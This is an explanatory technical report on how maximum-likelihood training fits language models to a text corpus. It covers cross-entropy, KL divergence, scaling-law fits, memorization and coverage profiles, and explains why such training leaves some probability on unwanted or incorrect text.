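# Maximum-likelihood training of language models and why it makes their outputs hard to constrain

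## Language models as probability distributions over text

A language model is a mathematical function that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to write. The program computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Developers obtain the probabilities by maximum-likelihood training. They collect a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjust the numerical weights of a neural network to make the corpus as probable as they can. This produces a *base model*. *Post-training* is everything the developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant, using chosen examples or rewards.

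Developers often want a language model to follow rules, such as never inventing a court case or never explaining how to make a nerve agent. Such a rule is a *hard constraint*, a condition that every output must meet. Likelihood training provides no way to specify one. It trains the model to approximate how frequently texts occur, and a frequency can be tiny without being zero. We need some mathematics, mostly just counting and logarithms, to work out how much of the difficulty of controlling language models comes from this fact and how much has other causes.

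### Tokens, the chain rule and the softmax

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, each of which is a word or part of a word. Vocabularies range from about ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare one is split into several.

This report uses two distributions over whole texts. The *data distribution*, P, gives the unknown probabilities of texts of the kind used for training. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes P as the distribution of a passage picked at random from all the text in a language. In practice, people choose which texts to collect, so P describes a kind of text rather than a whole language. The *model distribution*, Q, gives the probabilities that the trained model assigns to texts.

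Nobody can write Q down as a list. With 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens. The chain rule of probability gets round this by splitting the probability of a whole text (the joint probability of its tokens) into a product of next-token probabilities:

Q(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = Q(x₁) × Q(x₂ | x₁) × Q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × Q(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The bar means "given". The equation is an identity, so it requires no assumptions about language. To score a 100-token text, a model computes 100 lists of 50,000 probabilities and multiplies one entry from each.

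A text also has to stop, so model builders add an end-of-text token, which the model gives a probability at each step like any other token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, that without this token the probabilities of all one-word texts would sum to one, as would those of all two-word texts, so the model would define a separate distribution for every length.

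Even with an end-of-text token, a model can put probability on texts that never end. Suppose a model's chance of stopping at step n is 1/n² from the second step on. The chances of continuing at each step multiply to one half, so half of the probability falls on infinite texts. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a model as *tight* if it puts no probability on infinite texts. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that many popular families of language model are tight, so for those families Q is a valid probability distribution over finite texts.

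The network does not produce probabilities directly. For a given context it computes one real number z for each token in the vocabulary, the token's *logit*, and the *softmax* function converts the list:

Q(v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "sat" exceeds that of "ran" by 0.69, "sat" is about twice as probable, whatever the other logits are. Since the exponential of a finite number is never zero, a softmax model gives every token some probability in every context. The *support* of a distribution over texts is the set of texts with nonzero probability, so the support of an unmodified softmax model is every text the vocabulary can spell, up to the model's length limit.

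### A corpus of ten texts

If a corpus contains "the cat sat" six times, "the cat ran" three times and "the dog ran" once, its *empirical distribution*, written P̂, gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. P̂ is distinct from P, the distribution from which the corpus was sampled.

We can estimate the next-token probabilities by counting. Nine of the ten texts continue "the" with "cat", so P̂(cat | the) = 0.9. Six of those nine continue with "sat", so P̂(sat | the cat) = 2/3. The chain rule then gives "the cat sat" a probability of 1 × 0.9 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.6. The first factor is for "the" and the last is for the end-of-text token, both of which are certain in this corpus.

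The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed text. For ten independent texts, this is the product of their ten probabilities. The counted distribution gives 0.6⁶ × 0.3³ × 0.1, about 0.000126. A model that treats the three sentences as equally probable gives (1/3)¹⁰, about 0.000017, so the counted distribution is better by this measure. Such products shrink so fast that a computer soon rounds them to zero, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

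The *entropy* of a distribution is its average negative log-probability:

H(P̂) = − Σ P̂(x) log₂ P̂(x) = 1.295 bits per text

No code can store texts from this source in fewer than 1.295 bits on average. The chain rule splits this total by token. The choice between "cat" and "dog" contributes 0.469 bits. The last word contributes 0.826 bits on average, because it is uncertain in nine texts out of ten and has an entropy of 0.918 bits in those.

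*Cross-entropy* is the same average with the model's probabilities inside the logarithm, H(P̂, Q) = − Σ P̂(x) log₂ Q(x). The uniform model's cross-entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. People who train language models track this number, usually per token, and call it the *cross-entropy loss*. They often convert it into *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a uniform choice among ten tokens. Each text in the small corpus has four tokens, counting the end marker, so the counted distribution has a perplexity of 1.25 and the uniform model has a perplexity of 1.32.

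The gap between 1.585 and 1.295 is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the excess cost of using the wrong distribution. There are two of them for any pair of distributions:

forward: KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

reverse: KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]

Both divergences are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. The forward divergence averages over text from the data, and the reverse divergence averages over text from the model. With the ten-text corpus as the data, the uniform model has a forward divergence of 0.290 bits and a reverse divergence of 0.347 bits.

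### Why maximising likelihood minimises a divergence

Write out the forward divergence from the corpus to the model and separate the logarithm:

KL(P̂||Q) = Σ P̂(x) log P̂(x) − Σ P̂(x) log Q(x)

The first sum is minus the entropy of the corpus. It does not depend on the model's weights, so training does not change it. In the second sum, P̂(x) is the count of text x divided by the number of texts N, so the sum equals (1/N) Σ log Q(xᵢ) over the observed texts, which is the log-likelihood of the corpus divided by N. Any increase in this quantity lowers the divergence by the same amount, so the weights that maximize the likelihood also minimize the divergence.

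*Principles of Maximum Likelihood and Generative Learning* (Fioretto, 2026) makes the same argument for the true distribution P. The goal is to maximize the expected log-probability of fresh text drawn from P. Because P is unknown, this expectation can't be computed, so training maximizes the average log-probability over the corpus instead. A model *overfits* when it predicts the corpus much better than fresh text from the same source.

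No distribution can fit the ten texts better than plain counting, because the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only at Q = P̂. But counting gives "the dog sat" a probability of zero, so the sentence's negative log-probability is infinite. If the source produces that sentence even once in a million texts, the divergence from P to the counted distribution is infinite too. The counted distribution also cannot generate any text outside the corpus. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin judge a model by the probability it gives to a separate test set that was not used in training.

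The solution is to keep the model from treating every context separately. Suppose the probability of the last word can depend on its position but not on the animal. Counting over all ten texts then gives "sat" a probability of 0.6 and "ran" 0.4 after either animal, so "the dog sat" has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

| | Counted | Uniform over three texts | Same verbs for both animals |
|---|---|---|---|
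| the cat sat | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.54 |
| the cat ran | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.36 |
| the dog ran | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.04 |
| the dog sat | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Cross-entropy on the corpus (bits) | 1.295 | 1.585 | 1.440 |
| Forward KL from the corpus (bits) | 0 | 0.290 | 0.144 |

The restricted model fits the corpus slightly worse than counting does, and it gives probability 0.06 to a sentence that does not appear in the corpus. This is an example of *misspecification*, which means that no setting of the model's probabilities reproduces the corpus exactly. The model's forward divergence is only 0.144 bits, but its reverse divergence is infinite because the unseen sentence's share of the corpus is zero. Maximum likelihood minimizes only the forward divergence, and this choice of direction affects which errors a trained model makes.

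### Why the logarithm

The logarithm is one of many functions that increase with the probability of the observed text, so choosing it needs a justification. Statisticians study such functions as *scoring rules*, which are formulas that grade a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities.

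Scoring a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened rewards overconfidence. Suppose "the cat" is followed by "sat" two times in three and by "ran" otherwise. Forecasting "sat" at its true probability of 2/3 scores 0.556 on average, while forecasting it with certainty scores 0.667. A model trained to maximize this score would always write "the cat sat" and never "the cat ran". Under the log loss, where lower is better, forecasting the true probability does best. Its average loss is 0.918 bits, compared with 1.209 bits for a forecast of 0.9. A forecast of certainty has infinite loss because "ran" sometimes follows.

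Other rules are also strictly proper. The Brier score is 2p minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of the outcome that occurred. For whole texts, that sum has about 10^470 terms. The log loss has no such sum because it is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability of what was observed. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, cite José Bernardo's 1979 result that any rule both proper and local is the logarithm, up to a rescaling and a term the forecaster cannot influence. The survey *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives the uniqueness result for differentiable rules and notes that minimising the log score on data is the same as maximum likelihood estimation.

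Locality and the chain rule work together. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the loss on a whole text is exactly the sum of the losses on its tokens:

− log Q(x) = − Σ_t log Q(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁)

Training can therefore proceed one next-token prediction at a time and still fit the joint distribution. The log loss is not the only loss that allows this, despite what the uniqueness theorem suggests. Shao and colleagues apply the Brier score to each next-token prediction separately, where the sum runs over a vocabulary and takes little compute. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would also match every conditional probability, and hence P. Unlike the log loss, however, the total of these per-token losses does not equal a score on the whole text.

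### From letter tables to neural networks

Shannon (1948) treated English as a random process before computers made the idea useful. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, he wanted to know how briefly an engineer could encode a message, so he built a series of imitations of English. He started with letters chosen with equal probability, then used letters at their English frequencies, then letters that depended on the one or two before, and then words. The last imitation, in which each word depended on the previous one, produced the stretch "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Shannon acknowledged that messages often have meaning, but wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". That was correct for a telegraph company, because whether a message is true doesn't affect how long it takes to send.

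Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) measured how predictable English is. Using letter frequencies alone, he estimated its entropy at 4.14 bits per letter, and using tables of letter pairs lowered the estimate to 3.56. To capture longer dependencies, he had a person guess a passage letter by letter and told them the right answer after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the person guessed 89 correctly on the first try. From experiments like this, with up to a hundred letters of context, Shannon estimated the entropy of ordinary literary English at about one bit per letter.

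Language models in the following decades used his method with larger tables. An *n-gram* model estimates the probability of a word from the n − 1 words before it, by counting, as in the corpus of cats and dogs. It likewise gives zero probability to sequences that never occur in its corpus. Jurafsky and Martin count pairs of eight words, among them "want", "eat" and "lunch", in 9,332 questions put to a restaurant information system. Although the words go well together, half of the 64 possible ordered pairs never occur. Longer contexts make the problem worse, because almost every long sentence is new, and even the whole web does not supply usable counts for sentences.

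Neural language models, developed from about 2000, replaced the table with a computation. The network turns the context into a vector of several thousand numbers and computes each token's logit from how well that vector matches the token's own vector. It learns to give similar vectors to contexts with similar continuations, so what it learns from one context carries over to others that never occurred in the training data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights for this computation. Earlier *recurrent* networks read the context in sequence, while today's *transformers* compare all its positions with one another. Aboulalaâ points out that both designs use the same softmax, chain rule and loss.

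### What a high probability means

If all six people who wrote "the cat sat" were mistaken and the cat had run each time, the counts and the figures in the table would be the same. Aboulalaâ writes of the data distribution, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct." No term in the loss depends on whether the text is true. When a model gives a token a probability of 0.7, that is an estimate of how often the token follows such a context in text like the training data, not a measure of confidence in a claim.

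Low probability is an equally poor sign of error. Jurafsky and Martin use the restaurant corpus to calculate a probability of 0.000031 for "I want English food", which is a good sentence. Most good sentences have tiny probabilities because each is one of an enormous number of things somebody might have written. Comparing the probabilities of two texts is more informative than looking at one alone, but it shows only which text is more usual.

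The same holds for safety. If the corpus includes a forum archive where people asked for explosives recipes and received them, likelihood training raises the probability of those recipes as continuations of such questions, as it does for all other text in the corpus. A prompt conditions the distribution on how a text begins, and Fioretto notes that conditioning alone cannot in general guarantee correct facts or a feasible plan. Likelihood also does not measure what a user wants from an answer. If most writers give the same wrong answer to a question, a model that matched P perfectly would give that answer most of the time.

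## How training fits the model to its data, and how close it gets

Training begins with random weights, so the model's first predictions carry no information about language. The training program then makes a long series of small changes to the weights, each meant to lower the loss on part of the corpus.

### One training step

Developers join the documents of the corpus into one long stream, with a marker between them, and cut the stream into blocks of equal length (4,096 tokens in Aboulalaâ's example). Blocks cut from the same article resemble each other, so they are only roughly independent samples from P. At each training step, the program picks a small random set of blocks, called a *minibatch*.

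The network reads a block of text and computes a next-token distribution at every position. It computes each distribution from the real text before that position, not from its own earlier predictions, which is one reason errors can build up later when it generates text on its own. The program then computes the cross-entropy loss for the step from the probabilities these distributions gave to the actual next tokens.

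Next the program computes the *gradient*, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. A large model has billions of weights, but an algorithm called *backpropagation* finds all these slopes together by working backwards through the network's layers with the chain rule of calculus. The program then moves the weights a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

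The *learning rate* sets the size of the step. A minibatch gives only an estimate of the gradient for the whole corpus, but the estimate is right on average because the blocks are a random sample. Developers commonly use a refinement called Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

### The gradient is predicted minus observed

The weights affect the loss only through the logits, so the gradient on the logits comes first. For one position where the observed token is x, the definition of the softmax gives

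− log Q(x) = − z_x + log Σ_u exp(z_u)

Using natural logarithms, we can differentiate this expression with respect to the logit z_v of any token v. The first term gives −1 if v is the observed token and 0 if it isn't. The second term gives exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u), which is Q(v). The gradient on each logit is therefore the predicted probability minus the observed outcome, which is 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all others.

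Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to "sat", "ran" and "slept" after "the cat", and the training text continues with "slept". To keep the arithmetic short, we apply the gradient step directly to the logits, with a learning rate of 1.

| | sat | ran | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Observed outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient on the logit | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
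| Probability after the step | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The loss at this position falls from 2.30 to 1.12 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms; one nat is 1.44 bits). But the probability of "ran" also rose, even though "ran" was not in the text. Its logit fell by only 0.2 while the logit of "sat" fell by 0.7, so some of the probability that "sat" lost went to "ran". For very small steps, an unobserved token's probability rises exactly when it is below the sum of all tokens' squared probabilities minus the observed token's probability. Here that threshold is 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44.

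*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the same loss as a reward for choosing a token. The reward is 1 divided by the token's current probability for the observed token, and zero for every other token. Training lowers the other tokens' probabilities only because all the probabilities must add up to one. Their total must fall, as it did from 0.9 to 0.68 in the example, but an individual token's probability need not. The paper's conclusion that the probabilities of competing tokens must decrease is therefore true only of their total.

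So the step uses only the fact that "slept" came next here. The loss doesn't measure whether "ran" would have been false, dangerous or just as good. If a developer wants the model never to write "ran" after "the cat", the only way to specify that in likelihood training is to leave "ran" out of the corpus.

Over many steps, training does lower the probability of a token that never follows a given context. Averaged over all the places where a context occurs, the gradient on the logit of v is Q(v | context) − P(v | context), which is zero when the two agree. If v never follows the context, the gradient is Q(v | context), so the logit falls more slowly as the probability shrinks. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of two tokens that start out equally likely, and train on text that contains only one of them. With steps of size 1 on the logits, the probability of the absent token after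 t steps is about 1/(2t). It falls to about 1 in 2,000 after a thousand steps and 1 in 2 million after a million, but never reaches zero.

### A step in one context changes others

Real training changes weights rather than logits, and all contexts use the same weights, so a training step on one context can change the logits in others. This is easiest to see in the last layer of the network, where the logit of a token is the inner product of a context vector h and a token vector u. When the text continues "the cat" with "slept", the gradient step adds 0.9 × h times the learning rate to the vector u for "slept". In another context, with vector h′, this changes the logit of "slept" by 0.9 × (h · h′) times the learning rate. The logit rises a lot if the two context vectors are similar, stays the same if they are perpendicular, and falls if they point in opposite directions.

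If a network gives "the dog" and "the cat" similar vectors, training on "the cat slept" also raises the probability of "slept" after "the dog", even if the training data never mentions a sleeping dog. This transfer lets the model handle new text, but it also prevents training from adjusting the probability of one text in isolation. The training step also changes the earlier layers, which compute h for every context, so the side effects spread further than the formula for the last layer suggests. Whether a side effect is welcome depends on which contexts the network represents as similar, which the developers do not choose directly.

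### The closest available distribution

Even with an unlimited corpus and a program that always found the best weights, the model distribution would equal P only if some setting of the weights reproduced P. Aboulalaâ notes that in general none does. Maximum likelihood then approaches the member of the family with the smallest forward divergence KL(P||Q), which statisticians call the *information projection* of P onto the family.

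The restricted model of cats and dogs, for example, would still give "the dog sat" a probability of 0.06 after training on ten million texts in the same proportions, even though the phrase never occurs in them. More data of the same kind does not help, because the error comes from the model family.

Every softmax model has this problem in one narrow sense, because it cannot match a probability of exactly zero. A network with hundreds of billions of weights is far more flexible than a table with two free numbers, and its closest fit may be very good. Nobody can verify this for natural text, because the true distribution P is unknown.

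In practice, training does not reach even the closest fit to P that the model can achieve. The corpus is finite, so the weights that fit it best are not the weights that fit P best. The loss is also not a convex function of the weights, so gradient descent run for a limited number of steps is not guaranteed to find the lowest point. Developers usually say a model has *converged* when its loss has stopped falling noticeably, not when its weights have settled on unique values. Many settings of the weights define the same distribution. For example, renumbering the units within a layer does not change any output.

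### Splitting the loss into entropy and divergence

On fresh text, as on the ten-text corpus, the cross-entropy is the sum of an entropy and a divergence:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P||Q)

The entropy is uncertainty in the text itself, which no predictor can remove, and the divergence is the model's error. The loss measures only their sum. A loss of 2 bits per token could come from a perfect model of text with an entropy of 2 bits per token, or from a model with a divergence of 1 bit per token on text with an entropy of 1 bit per token.

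We can measure the sum using only the model's probabilities for a sample of real text, but measuring the divergence also requires the true probability P(x) of each text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the divergence therefore cannot in general be estimated from data. We can still compare two models on the same text, because the entropy cancels when we subtract one loss from the other. The difference in loss equals the difference in divergence, so it shows which model is closer to P and by how much, but not how far either is from P.

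*Scaling laws* offer an indirect estimate. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to their losses. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known version in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + A / W^α + B / D^β

W is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants to be fitted. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. If α were one third, a developer would need eight times as many weights to halve the second term. Only E remains when both W and D are infinite, so people often read E as the entropy of the text and the other two terms as the divergence.

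Fitting the five constants is delicate. In the standard procedure, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes it, an optimizer adjusts them to bring the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses closer together, using a penalty that limits the influence of outliers. The optimizer runs from each of 4,500 starting points on a grid, and the researchers keep the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* calls the grid's boundaries and spacing entirely heuristic.

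The original fit also contained mistakes. Hoffmann's team used three methods to work out how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data, and the method based on this formula disagreed with the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the optimizer had stopped too early. Rounding the published constants had also added a substantial bias. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500. When Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula, the method based on it agreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and found that its advice on dividing the budget held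 up.

This is good evidence for the advice but not for E as a measure of entropy. E is the same however the budget is divided, so the advice could be right even with a badly wrong value of E. Also, even if the formula holds all the way to infinity, E equals the entropy only if ever larger models of this type can approximate P arbitrarily closely. If they can't, E also includes the divergence that remains at the closest fit. The fitted value is therefore at best an upper bound on the entropy, and it comes from extrapolating far beyond any existing model.

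### Rare sentences and damaged ones

The loss is an average, so it also doesn't show where the errors lie. Measuring them requires text whose true probabilities are known. For *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) generated such text with a language model. They trained a network of the GPT-2 type, OpenAI's 2019 design, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, for which they could compute the true probabilities P exactly. They then trained new networks on a million sentences of this language and compared P with the new networks' probabilities Q on 500,000 further sentences.

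The new networks gave most of the test sentences too little probability. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because its average in log-probability is the forward divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. The experiment showed that the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences and that the networks did not offset it by giving the most common sentences too much probability, so LeBrun and colleagues had to look for the missing probability elsewhere.

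Researchers damaged each test sentence up to 30 times by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing random tokens, which produced 15 million mostly ill-formed sequences. Compared with the source, the trained network gave too little probability to unusual but well-formed sentences, but as the damage increased, it began to give too much. Each garbled sequence still had a tiny probability, but there are enormously many such sequences.

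In another run, the researchers drew 500,000 fresh sentences for each of 60 rounds, 30 million in total. The error fell at first, then levelled off across most of the range of probabilities. Misspecification is an unlikely explanation, at least for the network with the same architecture as the source, because that architecture could represent the source's distribution. The remaining error must come from how much the network could learn from the sample and how the training program searched for weights.

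These networks were tiny by current standards, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about today's models. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language probably has less structure than a human one. They suspect this made it easier to learn than a human language, since the networks did better on artificial languages with higher entropy.

Rare text is likely to remain difficult even as the training data grows. I. J. Good showed in 1953 that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. In the corpus of ten texts, only "the dog ran" occurs once, so the estimate is 1 in 10. In language, this share declines very slowly as the sample grows. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains why with a simplified model in which item frequencies follow a power law, so a growing sample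 keeps reaching new, rarer items.

Suppose the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/i^a, with a greater than 1. The chance of drawing an item that occurred once in a sample of m then falls roughly as m^(1/a − 1). With a thousand times more data, this chance falls by a factor of ten if a = 1.5, but only by about half if a = 1.1. If facts and phrases in text are distributed this way, larger corpora will always contain a great many that occur only once.

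### Memorized text

A model can instead overestimate the probability of text it has been trained on many times. LeBrun and colleagues also trained a network repeatedly on the same million sentences. Around the fifth pass, it gave these sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, while still underestimating those of sentences outside the training set. But the likelihood of the corpus is highest when each sentence's probability equals its frequency in the corpus, which is 10⁻⁶ for a sentence that occurs once in a million. One of the sample sentences, about fisheries in a financial crisis, has a true probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, so a network with enough capacity can keep lowering its training loss until it has made this sentence a trillion times too probable. Developers guard against this by stopping when the loss on held-out text stops falling, and by making few passes over the data.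 According to Chen and colleagues, large language models are typically trained for one pass over their corpus or less.

Training for a single pass does not prevent memorization when the corpus contains copies. A software licence that appears on 10,000 web pages contributes 10,000 times as much to the total gradient as a page that appears once. This repetition can lead to verbatim output, because small improvements in next-token prediction compound over a long passage. If the model gives each token of the licence a probability of 0.99, given the tokens before it, then by the chain rule it reproduces the next 200 tokens without an error with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent. At 0.999 per token, the figure is 82 percent.

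Whether this counts as a fitting error depends on what P describes. If P describes web pages as they are, the licence is that common and the rest of it almost always follows its opening words, so a model that recites it is fitting P well. The same would be true of a copied passage that was a copyrighted poem or somebody's home address, and in those cases a better fit makes the model's behavior worse. Developers who remove duplicates from the corpus change the distribution that the model is trained to match.

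### Coverage

For long texts, even a useful model can have a very large divergence from the data distribution. By the chain rule, the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the average divergences for its tokens. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 5,000 tokens, so the logarithm of the model's probability for a text is on average 50 too low, a factor of more than 10²¹. Chen and colleagues argue that such a model often still has a realistic chance of writing what the data distribution writes, because a few texts on which the model does extremely badly can dominate the average.

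They measure instead how often the model does badly. For a number of attempts k, the *coverage profile* is

Cov_k = the probability, for a response y drawn from P, that P(y | prompt) / Q(y | prompt) ≥ k

A low value is good. If Cov₁₀₀₀ is 0.02, 2 percent of the responses in the data have less than about a thousandth of the probability they should have. In the cats-and-dogs example, the restricted model's ratios are 1.1 for "the cat sat", 0.8 for "the cat ran" and 2.5 for "the dog ran". Only "the dog ran" has a ratio above 2, and it makes up a tenth of the corpus, so Cov₂ is 0.1. Cov₃ is zero because no ratio reaches 3.

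The number k relates to *best-of-k sampling*, in which a program draws k responses from a model and keeps the one that some test scores highest. Chen and colleagues prove that a low coverage profile is enough for this to work nearly as well as drawing from P, given somewhat more than k attempts. They also prove that for any model with a high profile, there is some task on which best-of-k falls short. The divergence gives only a loose upper bound on the profile, Cov_k ≤ KL(P||Q) / (ln k − 1). With a divergence of 50 nats, k must exceed e⁵¹ for the bound to fall below 1, the profile's maximum possible value.

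The simplest case is a source that produces a rare response with probability p and a common one otherwise. Maximum likelihood sets the model's probability to the observed frequency. If p is 0.001 and the corpus has 1,000 examples, there is a 37 percent chance that the rare response never appears in it. The model then gives that response a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.001 for every k, because the source produces the missing response only one time in a thousand. With a much larger corpus, the observed frequency will almost certainly be at least half of p, so the model covers the rare response at any k above 2. A response can be missing from the data only if it is rare, so its absence adds little to the profile.

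Chen and colleagues extend this argument to models of sequences. If a model gives 5 percent of 10,000 training texts a thousandth or less of their true probability, it loses at least ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, of log-likelihood relative to P on each of those 500 texts, or about 3,450 nats in total. To have the maximum likelihood, it would have to make up this loss by giving the other texts more probability than P does. Luck could make up a little of the loss, but hardly thousands of nats, because no distribution can beat P by much on text that P produced. So the model is not the maximum-likelihood choice. The argument depends on how many texts the model fails on, not on how badly it fails on each, so the length of the texts does not enter directly. The resulting bound on Cov_k falls as the number of training texts grows, and part of it also falls as k increases.

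The divergence has no such guarantee. Chen and colleagues construct a family of models with a single adjustable weight. For any training method that picks a member of this family, there is a source in the family for which the divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one in four, where H is the length of the texts and n is the number of texts.

Their experiments show the same contrast in small transformers that learn to find paths through graphs. A graph consists of layers of four nodes, and some nodes are dead ends. In 94 percent of the problems only one path works. In 5 percent, half of the layers offer two usable nodes, and the correct choice follows a rule that depends on every usable node in the graph, which the model cannot learn from the data provided. In the last 1 percent, the training paths choose at random among 16 valid ones. Consider an idealized model that solves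 the easy problems and picks evenly among the valid paths in the others:

| Layers between start and target | P/Q on a problem with the hard rule | Divergence (nats) | Cov₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

In the trained networks, too, divergence at the end of training was proportional to path length, and coverage did not depend on it.

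The theorem assumes *realizability*, the opposite of misspecification, which means that P is a member of the model family. The proof needs this because it compares the chosen model with P as another candidate. The theorem also applies to the model that exactly maximizes the likelihood. For ordinary gradient descent in a simplified linear model, Chen and colleagues find that coverage can get worse with length, although rescaling the gradients fixes this.

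Without realizability, meaning that the model family doesn't contain the true data distribution, maximum likelihood can choose the wrong model even when the family contains one with perfect coverage. In one construction, the first of two candidate models is slightly off on nearly all prompts, while the second is exactly right on those but gives far too little probability to a correct answer on a few rare prompts. The first model's small errors add up to more than the second's concentrated error, so with probability at least one in four, maximum likelihood selects the model that fails badly on the rare prompts.

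Something similar happened in another graph experiment. Nine tenths of the problems followed one rule and a tenth followed the opposite rule, and the network could not determine which rule applied. Its loss is 0.69 nats if it splits its probability evenly between the two answers and 0.33 nats if it splits it 90 to 10, so training pushes it towards 90 to 10. But with an even split the network finds either answer within a few attempts, while with a 90 to 10 split it gives the minority answer a probability of only 0.1 even when that answer is correct. In the experiment, the divergence fell throughout training, while coverage improved at first and then deteriorated. The network with the lowest loss was not the best one for repeated sampling, which is one reason to be careful about forecasting a model's abilities from its loss.

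Good coverage helps developers who want to find correct answers among many samples, or to reward them in post-training, but it applies equally to text they want to exclude. Suppose that, for each request for an explosives recipe, a tenth of the responses in the data are recipes, and that Cov₁₀₀ is 0.01 on such requests. The theorems of Chen and colleagues imply that about 4,600 attempts have at least an 80 percent chance of producing a recipe if the base model is used without other safeguards. The coverage profile also doesn't limit how much probability a model gives to text that P never produces. A model that put half of its probability on nonsense and distributed the other half in proportion to P would have a ratio of 2 on every real text, so its coverage profile would be zero for every k above 2.

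## Why the likelihood loss gives probability to wrong text, and what other losses do

Maximum likelihood minimizes the forward divergence, KL(P||Q), which penalizes a model more for leaving out real text than for including bad text. An imperfect model trained this way tends to give some probability to nearly everything people write, and also to a good deal that they would not write. The reverse divergence, KL(Q||P), penalizes including bad text more, so a model trained to minimize it tends to leave out some real text but include less bad text.

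A text x adds P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)] to the forward divergence. If x makes up half of the data and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, this term is 1.96 nats. Each further tenfold cut in the model's probability adds another 1.15 nats, without limit. For a text that never occurs in the data, the term is zero, whatever probability the model gives it. Giving such a text probability raises the divergence only because it leaves less for the texts that do occur.

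In the reverse divergence, the same text adds Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]. This term is large when the model often writes something rare in the data, and infinite when the model writes something the data never contain. But if the model almost never writes a text that is in the data, Q(x) is close to zero, and so is the term. People therefore call the forward divergence *mass-covering* and the reverse divergence *mode-seeking*, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

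Consider a source that produces two good texts, A and B, equally often, and a bad text once in a thousand times. A developer has to choose between two models of it:

| | Data | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.4995 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Text B | 0.4995 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Bad text | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.35 | 1.61 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 1.46 | 0.64 |

Maximum likelihood selects model 1, even though it writes the bad text 30 percent of the time, 300 times too often. This is because model 2 gives B only a fiftieth of its true probability, which adds 1.95 nats to its forward divergence. The reverse divergence selects model 2, because the bad text alone adds 1.71 nats to model 1's total. Model 2 writes the bad text only 1 percent of the time, but a user who needs text B would have to draw about a hundred samples to get it.

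### How much probability leaves the data, and where it goes

Suppose a model puts a share ε of its probability on texts the data distribution never produces, and divides the rest among real texts in the right proportions. Every real text then has 1 − ε times its true probability, so the forward divergence is

KL(P||Q) = − ln(1 − ε)

Leaking 1 percent of the probability to text outside the data adds 0.01 nats to the loss, leaking 30 percent adds 0.36, and leaking half adds 0.69. The total forward divergence therefore penalizes probability outside the data, and Aboulalaâ's statement that it places "zero penalty" there is true only of the individual terms in the sum.

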